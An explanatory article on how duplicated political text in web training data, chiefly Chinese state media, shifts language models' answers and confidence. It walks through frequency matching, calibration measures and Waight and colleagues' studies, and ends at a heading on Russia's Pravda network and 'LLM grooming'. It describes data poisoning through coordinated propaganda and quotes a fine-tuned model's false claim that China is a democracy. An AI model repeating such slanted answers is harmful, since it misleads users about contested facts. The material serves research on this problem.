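# How repeated political text on the web affects what language models believe and how confident they are

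## Repeated text, model beliefs and calibration: the basic ideas

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting how existing text continues. Their developers gather most of that text from the web, where many pages carry identical or nearly identical political writing, such as news agency dispatches, government statements, press releases and mirrored sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, describes a network of over 190 pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Other repetition is harder to see. Researchers who studied Chinese state media, quoted by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), describe "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages".

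A model trained on such text might recite it on request, adopt its wording, state the repeated figure as true, or state that figure with more confidence than the evidence supports. A model can show any of these effects without the others, and most experiments measure only one, so the terms need to be used carefully.

### How a model learns from text

Developers begin with pretraining, which Chang and Bergen (2023) describe in their survey, *Language Model Behavior*. Software cuts the training text, called the corpus, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually 30,000 to 250,000 of them. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that comes next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over the whole corpus,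 and these successive adjustments are called gradient descent.

The corrections reduce the loss, also called log loss or cross-entropy. For one token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05.

Suppose now that one stretch of text, say "The number of people killed was", occurs many times in the corpus. Figure A follows it n_A times and figure B follows it n_B times. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, the total loss over these occurrences is

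−n_A log q − n_B log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = n_A / (n_A + n_B). The loss is lowest when each figure's probability equals its share of the training text, which is called frequency matching. The result does not depend on which figure is true or where each occurrence came from.

Real models come fairly close to this in simple cases. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote short biographies of invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with one contradictory fact, such as a different university. They trained four models of roughly one to four billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on the collection. The average probabilities of the two competing answers were 0.43 and 0.41 in the first model, 0.39 and 0.40 in the second, 0.34 and 0.35 in the third, and 0.36 and 0.37 in the fourth. However, an even split is the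 easiest case, and the result would look the same if the models gave equal probability to any two answers in their training data, however often each appeared.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, also used an even split, with each mathematical problem appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, models of every size up to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability. When the errors were scattered, the largest of these models gave the correct solution more probability than the wrong one.

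*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) provides some evidence on uneven shares in a natural corpus. It counted which verb tenses accompany which years in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose corpus is public. The model's own choices of tense were closer to those counts than to a random baseline. This shows that the model's choices tend towards the frequencies in its training text, but not that they match them exactly. Models may also exaggerate differences in frequency. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that models of the same general design, when they recommend products, can turn small differences in frequency into large differences in exposure.

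The derivation holds only for one exact stretch of words, which matters for political text because users seldom word a question like any passage in the corpus. A model may generalise more readily to a new question from eighty differently worded articles than from eighty identical ones, which only repeat how the same sentences continue. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether every copy still counts in full when the wording differs from the copied text.

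A program can turn these probabilities into the text a user reads by always choosing the most probable next token, which is called greedy sampling, or by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Under greedy sampling, an answer with a probability of 0.80 comes out every time.

### Four kinds of repetition

An exact copy matches the original text character for character. When forty provincial governments post a ministry's press release unaltered, the web gains forty exact copies but no new information about the release's subject.

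Near-duplicates are documents that differ in a few words, a header or the surrounding page. For example, a newspaper produces one when it runs a scripted article under its own headline and trims the last paragraph. The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* describes a search for such cases that compared five-word sequences from each Chinese web document with state-scripted articles and with text from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app. A search for identical documents would miss these matches.

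Near-duplicates are common in ordinary news as well. In a large news collection, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found near-duplicates for 99% of the 301 pages from one defence news site and 93% of the 1,022 pages from citizenwire.com. Counting only exact copies can therefore badly understate the repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined passages that occurred 32 times word for word in The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that a tenth of them also had more than 32 slightly altered copies.

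Templated documents share stock phrases or a fixed pattern, but each reports something different. For example, foreign ministries issue accounts of diplomatic meetings in which the two sides "held an in-depth exchange of views" and "reaffirmed their commitment", with the names and the date changed. These accounts describe different meetings in the same way, so templated text is more relevant to framing than to facts.

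Agreement between independent reports is evidence that they are right. If three observer missions each make their own count at different polling stations and arrive at the same turnout, they are unlikely to have all made the same error. Suppose a report of a given figure is four times as likely if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Two independent reports then multiply the odds that the figure is right by 16, while a report and its copy multiply them by only 4, because the copy would have appeared whether the figure was right or wrong.

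During pretraining, each occurrence adds to the loss in the same way, whatever its kind. Developers can change the proportions beforehand through deduplication, which removes exact or near copies from the corpus. How well this works depends on which copies their software recognises.

### Memorisation, belief and framing

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a passage from its training text. Researchers usually test it by giving the model the first half of the passage and checking whether it completes the second. Passing this test does not show how the model answers questions about the same event in other words. A model can recite a slogan in full and still contradict it when answering questions.

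Belief, as the word serves here, is a model's measurable preference for one answer over a competing answer, across different wordings of the question. It implies nothing about inner experience. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measure it with the log-likelihood difference:

D = log p(answer A) − log p(answer B).

Both probabilities are conditional on the same question. If an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. D is positive when the model gives A a higher probability than B, and negative when the reverse is true. If A has a probability of 0.80 and B has a probability of 0.20, D is log 4, or about 1.39.

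The measure is convenient but purely relative. Probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002 also give 1.39, although such a model would nearly always answer something else. The measure also tends to give longer answers lower scores, because it multiplies more probabilities together, although Churina and colleagues consider that the sum makes answers of different lengths comparable. In Krestnikov's experiment, the false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones. Restricting the comparison to solutions of equal length moved the range of the correct share from 43.5–48.8% to 46.7–49.3%.

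Paired comparisons can also mislead when a falsehood takes several forms. If half the training text gives the correct figure and the other half is spread evenly over five wrong ones, a model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.50 to the correct figure and 0.10 to each wrong one. The correct figure then wins every paired comparison, even though the text is evenly split between true and false. Krestnikov points out that a model can therefore appear to prefer the truth when the errors are merely scattered. The correct figure has no such advantage when propaganda repeats a single wrong one.

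The last part of the definition is needed because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Pham and colleagues put each question to their models in five versions. Each of the two answers came first in at least one version for between 49% and 69% of the people with contradictory biographies, depending on the model. Testing with a single prompt would have suggested a settled belief in many of these cases.

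The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement more likely to be true after seeing or hearing it repeatedly, even when they already know the correct answer. Churina and colleagues use it as an analogy for what repetition may do to a model, but only experiments on models can show whether the analogy holds.

Framing is the choice of terms, causes and actors a text uses to describe an event. "Police shot dead four protesters outside the ministry" and "Four people died after a crowd advanced on the ministry and police opened fire" can both be accurate. The first starts with the police shooting protesters, while the second mentions the crowd's advance before the shooting and suggests that one led to the other. A difference in log-likelihood can show which sentence a model is more likely to write, but not that the model is wrong, since both sentences may be true. A test of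 factual accuracy will therefore not detect a change of framing either.

### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Calibration can only be judged over a set of questions, not from a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that it is also separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

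The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the N answers into M bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc(m) is the share of them that are correct and conf(m) is their average confidence. Since the formula takes absolute values, it does not tell too much confidence from too little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore add a second measure:

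overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy.

Across their question sets, 11 models reported an average confidence of 88% and were right on 79% of questions, an overconfidence of nine percentage points. Overconfidence and expected calibration error (ECE) can each miss something the other shows. Suppose a model answers half of its questions with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half with 60% confidence and 80% accuracy. Its overconfidence is zero because the two errors cancel, but its ECE is 0.20. ECE is also flawed because its value depends on how researchers divide the answers into bins by confidence.

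The formulas require a confidence for each answer, which can be obtained in more than one way. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, for instance "80%". The derivation of frequency matching applies only to token probabilities, but users normally see only the text, including any hedges.

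Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely in calibration. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Token probability also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had originally answered. A finding that repeated text raised a model's confidence is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the confidence measure and the prompt.

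Pretraining gives some reason to expect good calibration of the first kind. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on all of those questions would reduce its loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. They find that models are well calibrated right after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward preferred answers.

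However, the argument assumes that the questions resemble the training text in the relevant respect. If the corpus repeats a false figure, training lowers the loss by moving the model's predictions towards that figure. The model may then be well calibrated when predicting the text of the next document but badly calibrated about what happened.

### What calibration can mean for a contested event

A contested event is one where political camps or states disagree about the facts, the causes or how to describe it. Measuring calibration means comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right, but usually only some of the claims in an account of a contested event can be checked.

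When people die in a street clash, the date, the place and the number of bodies that hospitals registered can be checked, at least in principle. The ordinary definition of calibration applies to questions about these facts, so over many such questions, a model's confidence should match the share of its answers that are correct. A figure is still checkable in principle if a government denies it, though the denial can make checking harder.

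Who provoked the clash may remain unresolved, and whether it was a riot or an uprising is partly a choice of words. We can still ask whether the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, and whether its answer tells the reader that a dispute exists. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of the second kind, in which models answer nuanced survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation, as if there were a consensus. They treat it as a form of miscalibration in which the range of a model's answers is narrower than the range of valid ones.

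*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model discloses disagreement among the documents it is given to answer from. The method splits the answer into single claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant for each claim. The first score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The second is the fraction of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over claims. Lower is better on both. A document that supports part of a claim counts as support, so an answer that reports both sides scores better than one that asserts only one side. The second score counts copies of the same document separately.

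### Eighty copies against twenty reports

In an invented example, a state news agency issues one dispatch giving the death toll from a clash as figure A, and 80 websites carry it. Twenty reporters investigate independently and publish the correct figure, B. Assume that the model's probabilities match the counts exactly and that no other figure appears.

| How the documents count | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of B | Log loss on B | log p(A) − log p(B) |
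|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every document counts | 80 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Deduplication merges 61 copies into one | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each independent source counts once | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

Frequency matching gives the false figure a probability of 0.80, and the log loss on the truth is 1.61. Counting each independent source once gives the true figure, B, a probability of 20/21 and reduces that loss to 0.05. Even this standard is cautious, because if all the sources were equally reliable and independent, multiplying their odds as in the observers' case would leave almost no doubt about B.

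Gradient descent, however, would move a model that gives B a probability of 20/21 back towards the false figure, A, because that model's average loss over the hundred documents is about 2.45, compared with 0.50 for a model that gives A a probability of 0.80.

Deduplication helps, but much of the problem remains if it misses some copies. If the software merges 61 of the 80 copies into one and misses the other 19, because each site changed the headline or cut a paragraph, 20 versions of the dispatch remain. The model then assigns a probability of 0.50, as though the evidence were evenly balanced, even though the dispatch is one source against twenty.

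On a test made up entirely of questions like this one, the model's overconfidence would be 0.80, because it would choose A with a confidence of 0.80 and always be wrong. Ten such questions in a general test of 1,000 would add only 0.008 to the average, so an ordinary calibration test could easily miss the effect. A measure that counts documents can even favor the false answer. If all hundred documents served as sources, flatly asserting A would get 0.20 on the second score of Liu and colleagues, while flatly asserting B would get 0.80, and the lower score would make A look better. A good answer would give B as the independently reported figure and say that A comes from a single official dispatch.

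Researchers disagree about how closely real models resemble this one. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, argue that repeated state media in the training text already shifts models' answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) finds little evidence of deliberate manipulation and points instead to search on topics with little credible coverage. A third view is that training favours accurate text over repeated falsehood. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe a possible mechanism for this. When true statements tend to occur beside other true statements, a model that separates true from false can better predict the text that follows.

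## The case that repeated state media already shifts model answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that a government that controls the press shapes much of what people write about it, and that state-owned outlets often publish without a paywall. Developers in other countries gather these pages because they are free and plentiful, and their models learn to describe the government as it describes itself. This can happen even if the government has no power over the developers and does not intend it.

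The argument rests on six studies. Five trace Chinese state media from a public training corpus to the answers of commercial models, and the sixth looks for a similar pattern in 37 other countries. The researchers concede that each result has other possible explanations, some harmless, but they claim that state control of the media explains all six together better than any alternative. A critic therefore needs either another explanation that covers all six or a reason to discount several of them.

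### State text in a public corpus

The researchers assembled two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, printed under central government directives between 2012 and 2022. The other has 198,872 articles from the study app Xuexi Qiangguo. They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages in 167 languages whose makers had already removed duplicates. Its Chinese-language part has about 189 million documents.

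For each pair of documents, a program computed the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this is

similarity = s / √(n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of five-word sequences in the two documents and s is the number they share. A similarity of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two documents with 400 sequences each reach that level if they share 80. An article with 400 sequences that appears whole on a web page with 10,000 also just reaches it, because 400 / √(400 × 10,000) is 0.2. The threshold therefore admits borrowed passages as well as complete articles surrounded by menus, advertisements and other stories. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among those with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

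The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that name political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. The same search using articles from Chinese Wikipedia, a collection of similar size, matched only 0.13%. The article's more striking comparison, that matches are 41 times as common as Wikipedia pages, is less direct because it compares copied text with pages hosted on one site.

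Only about 12% of the matched documents came from government or news sites on the researchers' list, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would leave about 88% of the matches in the corpus. The sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery maker. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the list is probably incomplete, so the true share from government and news sites may be higher.

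Most of the matches are not reprints. When the assistants checked whether the two documents in a pair had the same main subject, they most often found that at least one had no main subject, usually because the web page mixed several items. The researchers conclude that official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet probably accounts for more matches than reprinted scripts do. Much of the matching text is therefore closer to templated text than to copies or near-duplicates.

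The count also leaves out most of the ways the Chinese state influences writing. Adding 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the main state news agency, and transcripts of the evening television news raised match rates, and the matches remained concentrated in political documents. These results show that a model trained on such a corpus would be exposed to a great deal of official wording in text about Chinese politics. They don't show whether commercial developers train on similar text or whether it affects what their models write.

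### What commercial models can recite

Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so in the second study the researchers looked for traces of it in what the models could recite. They used a regression to pick out about 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other documents in CulturaX, and about 1,000 that best mark the other documents. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one using edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this number by the length of the longer text and counted a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4.

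Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases. One completed phrase began with Xi Jinping's doctrine and went on to the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences", two stock expressions of party loyalty.

Guesswork does not explain why the models did at least as well on the state phrases as on the ordinary ones. If official Chinese were formulaic enough, a model could guess the ending of a phrase without having seen the article. To test this, the team measured how many different ways each ten-word opening continues in a sample of 9.5 million documents. They used entropy, which is zero if only one continuation ever occurs. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary phrases, so the ordinary phrases were more predictable. Many of them were disclaimers that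 websites copy from one another.

The 0.4 threshold is lenient, since it allows nearly two fifths of the characters to differ. At a stricter 0.2, roughly half of the memorised state phrases still qualify. Waight and colleagues also tested longer passages, because a model might learn a slogan from any source. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had carried on the same day, drew three sentences at random from each, and prompted the models with the first half. The models produced 50 successful completions of 37 different passages, and 26 of those completions came from Claude 3 Opus.

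Some of those completions are weaker evidence than others. Several passages come from Xi's condolence telegrams after disasters abroad, and a model that knew the usual form of such telegrams could come close to the text without having memorized it. Other completions reproduce long stretches of party speeches nearly word for word, which is harder to explain unless the model saw the speech or long quotations from it.

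Of the six studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of literal copying, because the team chose passages that many newspapers had printed. However, it did not compare them with passages that few newspapers had printed, so it does not estimate how much each additional copy adds. It also measured memorisation rather than belief.

### Adding scripted news to an open model

Only the third study changes a model's training data. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, Meta's open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, which suited the experiment because its original training included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three collections of Chinese text. The first contained news articles scripted by the government. The second contained articles from the same state-controlled newspapers that the government had not scripted, matched to the first by broad topic,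 year and length. The third contained a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding documents that overlapped with state-coordinated text.

Each version of the model was trained on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, and the team saved a copy after every 6,400. It then trained every copy on the same 6,706 instructions with answers, nearly all in English, so that the models could respond to questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared every answer with that of the base model, which was trained on the same instructions but no extra Chinese text. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o judged the new answer more favourable to China, and 50% would mean no difference.

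All three collections raised the win rate, and scripted news raised it most. The win rate was already close to 80% after the first 6,400 scripted examples, which contained at most 3.3 million tokens.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, and power is concentrated in the central government | Yes, "to a certain extent" |
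| General Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, in a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted state news | No, it is a socialist state with a "hybrid" system | Yes, but with problems, such as government approval of candidates |
| Scripted state news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

Training on either kind of state news reversed the model's answer to the first question, and the model trained on scripts also called the country democratic. On the second question, the script-trained model omitted the base model's qualification. This might indicate greater stated confidence, but it is one example, and nobody measured confidence in this experiment. The model trained on web pages made a plain error about the party system, which shows that a flattering falsehood can also come from training text with no recognisable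 state script.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, and it spread to other languages roughly in proportion to the tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Of these, traditional Chinese and Japanese showed the largest shifts, Korean showed a smaller one, and English also changed somewhat. Answers to questions about other countries moved much less than answers to questions about China. The results were similar when the team used Llama 3.1 8B, when it trained fewer parameters, and when the judge rated each answer on its own instead of against the base model's.

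An anonymous referee, whose report *Nature* published with the article, considered the result unsurprising. The referee objected that government text is a small part of the Chinese material in a commercial corpus and sits among neutral and critical writing, whereas this model was given almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that government text makes up a large share of the material on leaders and institutions, as the first study shows, and that the two comparison collections separate the effect of scripts from that of Chinese text in general. They also pointed out that the instructions came after the propaganda, so the propaganda was not the last of the model's training data. They agreed that no outsider can reproduce a commercial training run.

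The reply answers only part of the objection. A share of up to 24% is still far from training on scripts alone, and the researchers note that models tend to give more weight to text that comes late in training. In this experiment, the scripts came after all the original pretraining text and were in a language the model had seen little of. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are scattered among billions of others. The scripts also had a smaller effect when the team translated the instructions into Chinese, and commercial developers presumably do some of their later training in Chinese. The experiment shows that such text can shift answers, but the size of the shift in Llama 2 is a poor guide to its size in a commercial model.

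The experiment also does not test the effect of copying. The team removed duplicates from both newspaper collections before training, and each successive saved model had trained on more standardised text. Measuring the effect of copies would require keeping the articles fixed and varying how often each occurs. The gap between scripted and unscripted news does not isolate the effect of consistent phrasing either, because the scripts may praise the government more. Matching by broad topic, such as local politics, cannot rule that out.

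### The same question in Chinese and in English

If Chinese text affects answers in Chinese more than answers in English, a commercial model trained on state media should give answers more favorable to the Chinese government when the user writes in Chinese. The fourth study tested this prediction, which the researchers had registered publicly beforehand. They asked GPT-3.5 in both languages about leaders, institutions and political systems, for example whether Xi Jinping is a dictator or whether the National People's Congress represents the people. They then translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer had come from which prompt, chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on its subject.

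For the 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which the article treats as no different from chance. On many individual questions about other countries, though, the assistants leaned clearly one way or the other, and these leanings roughly cancelled out in the average.

A larger version used a language model instead of the assistants to judge the answers, and covered six countries. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese, in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons. For Britain and the United States, neither prompt language consistently produced more favourable answers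 across the models. Correcting for the judge's errors, using a sample of pairs labelled by people, changed the estimates little.

In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues replaced their own questions with those of real users. They took 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. They added the second source because another referee remarked that people who agree to share their chats may not be typical users. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of 98 conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. Any slant could therefore reach readers who never asked the model anything.

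The most serious rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even where no official has told them what to write, and a model would learn that difference too. Waight and colleagues say their main task is to separate this influence from that of state media. The questions about other countries rule out a general tendency to be positive in Chinese, but not a fondness for China in particular. The favourable treatment of Russia and North Korea is somewhat better evidence of state media influence, since ordinary national pride is unlikely to extend to them, whereas Chinese state media often defend friendly governments. The third study also supports this explanation, because scripted news had more effect than Chinese web pages in general. But the web pages had some effect too, so at least part of the gap between languages could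 arise without scripts.

A second rival explanation is uneven training after pretraining. Developers may have taught their models to handle political questions carefully in English but less so in Chinese. If so, the two languages would differ even if the underlying text were equally slanted. In defending their work to the first referee, the researchers make the related point that a slant in the Chinese text would not obviously survive, because models share most of their parameters across languages and later training in one language often carries over to others.

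Comparing answers across languages can also miss an effect. If state media had shifted the English answers too, the gap between the languages would show only the difference between the two shifts. A company could also close the gap by translating every question into English behind the scenes, but any influence of state text on the English answers would remain.

To compare these gaps with the effect of direct state control, the team tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, against GPT-4o. DeepSeek's answer was the more favourable one for 99% of the prompts about China, in English as well as in Chinese. Its answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o's were more favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany. A developer under Chinese regulation can evidently produce a slant that does not depend on the user's language. However, the 99%, like the 75.3%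 and 88.2%, is a win rate, which measures how often one answer is more favourable and not by how much, so a small but consistent difference would give the same result as a large one.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study offers the best answer to the objection that models describe China more favorably in Chinese because people everywhere write fondly of their own country in their own language. If that is the reason, models should also describe Sweden more favorably in Swedish. If state control of the media is responsible, the preference should appear mainly for countries where the press is not free.

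Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries, excluding China, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. One country's media therefore probably dominate the text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English, and had a model judge which answer was more favourable. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, the annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

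Where the press is less free, answers in the national language were more often the favourable ones. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed hardly any difference between the languages, and the GPT models were if anything more critical in the national language. National affection alone would not produce this pattern, unless people in unfree countries are also fonder of their governments for reasons unrelated to the media.

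The pattern held when the team used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and also when it used Chinese, except in Claude 3 Sonnet. It mostly disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not arise because models give more favorable answers in certain languages regardless of the subject. Differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, which the researchers attribute to the models' reluctance to judge politicians.

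Still, this is a correlation across 37 countries, only ten of which fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Countries with an unfree press also tend to differ in wealth and in how much text their people publish online. A model trained on little text about a country in that country's language might default to bland, positive descriptions. The checks with the United States and China make this explanation less likely, but the training data could include plenty about those two countries in any language and little about Turkmenistan in Turkmen.

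All the models described so far date from 2024 or earlier, except DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available when the article appeared, and they report that the results held. Developers constantly change their data and later training, and either change could have removed the effect. The project's website presents the reruns as interactive pages, including an audit across models and one across countries. The reruns do not test the causal step, and the evidence for it is still the experiments with the two Llama models.

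### Flooding or censorship

A state can tilt the written record by flooding the web with coordinated official text or by censoring critical text. Waight and colleagues describe both, but their studies of commercial models cannot separate their effects. Suppose a free press would have left 40 favourable and 40 critical articles about a minister. A government that has 120 copies of the favourable articles published raises their share to 160 out of 200. A government that instead deletes 30 of the critical articles raises it to 40 out of 50. A model that matches frequencies gives the favourable view a probability of 0.80 in both cases, although only the first involves repetition.

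Perfect deduplication would restore an even balance in the first case but change nothing in the second, where the corpus contains no surplus copies. Only text from outside the censored web could help there.

The evidence for flooding comes mainly from the third study, in which adding scripted articles to the training data shifted the answers of a model previously trained on little Chinese text. That study also contains weak evidence for the other mechanism, censorship. Ordinary Chinese web pages raised favourability even after the team removed documents that overlapped with state-coordinated text. This may be because those pages had been through years of online censorship. They may also have reflected their writers' own views, or expressed official ideas in wording that the search missed.

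The researchers repeated the comparison of countries with five measures from V-Dem, a database on democracy. One records how often a government blocks political content online, which is closer to censorship, and another records how far the media can deliver a single political doctrine, which is closer to coordinated messaging. Both gave results similar to those from the press freedom index, perhaps because governments that do one usually do the other, so the comparison does little to separate their effects. A government's technical capacity to censor was a weaker predictor, partly because some countries, such as Haiti, have limited press freedom despite having little of this capacity.

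Paywalls may add to the imbalance without any action by the state. Independent newspapers increasingly charge for access, and some have sued AI companies over the use of their articles, while state outlets remain open. Waight and colleagues count this among the advantages of authoritarian governments. Even if the amount of propaganda stays fixed, it could make up a larger share of future training data as other reporting drops out.

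### Favourable answers and accurate ones

All the studies that compare answers measure favourability. The judges decided which of two answers reflects better on a country or a leader, and the more flattering answer may sometimes be the more accurate one. "China is a democratic country" conflicts with most definitions political scientists use, but many of the questions ask for an opinion or an overall evaluation and have no answer key. A shift in favourability is therefore evidence about framing and, on questions such as the one about autocracy, about belief. It is not evidence about calibration, because none of the six studies measured how sure the models were, either by asking them or by recording the probabilities they gave their answers. One check on the 37 countries did use probabilities, but these were the judge's probabilities that one answer was more favourable than the other.

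A supplementary study by the same team does use questions with documented answers. Waight and colleagues collected the official childhood vaccination schedules of 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age children should receive a given dose. Like propaganda departments, health ministries publish the same wording many times in the national language.

Whatever the language, the models most often gave the American schedule. Where the national schedule differs, they still gave the American age in 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. They gave the country's own age more often if its language is spoken mainly there. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate was 8% for a country with 60% of its language's speakers and 16.8% for one with 98%. These rates of agreement with official guidance are low, but the prompts did not name a country, so the American answer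 was not strictly wrong. The study shows that models can give a locally inappropriate version of a checkable fact, but it too did not measure confidence.

### Where the influence should be strongest

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large volume of text on its subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. Chinese state media meet the first two conditions but the third only in part. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but Chinese is scarce only compared with English, since a single public corpus contains 189 million Chinese documents.

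The researchers present these conditions as a hypothesis, and their evidence is uneven. The vaccine study supports the condition about exclusive languages because it compares countries that differ in this respect. The effect of volume is harder to judge because the win rate in the Llama 2 experiment was already near 80% at the first measurement, which left little room to see whether ten times as much text does more. The only evidence on consistent phrasing is the difference between scripted and unscripted news, which may reflect the scripts' content as much as their uniform wording.

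If the third condition is right, copied political text should have less influence in English, where it competes with a large and varied press in many countries. The vaccine results suggest that this protection has limits, and that a large enough volume of text can affect answers in other languages. The American schedule dominated the answers in dozens of languages, perhaps partly because about 43% of the countries in the study recommend the same ages.

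## The case that propaganda enters through search and missing coverage

Waight and colleagues describe an influence that can arise without any government intending it. Russia may be trying to create this kind of influence deliberately, through a network of websites called Pravda. On this theory, the network floods the web with copied articles so that language models will absorb them, a tactic its critics call "LLM grooming". Other researchers reply that chatbots mostly pick up Russian propaganda from the web searches they run while answering, especially on topics that credible news media have not covered.

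The dispute is about whether propaganda reaches a chatbot's answers through training or through retrieval. Training changes the model's parameters, also called weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. In retrieval, the chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, fetches several pages and adds their text to the prompt, which the model uses to write its answer. A falsehood published in the morning can therefore appear in an answer that afternoon without any retraining, and it may disappear from later answers once the page drops out of the search results.

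### The Pravda network and the grooming claim

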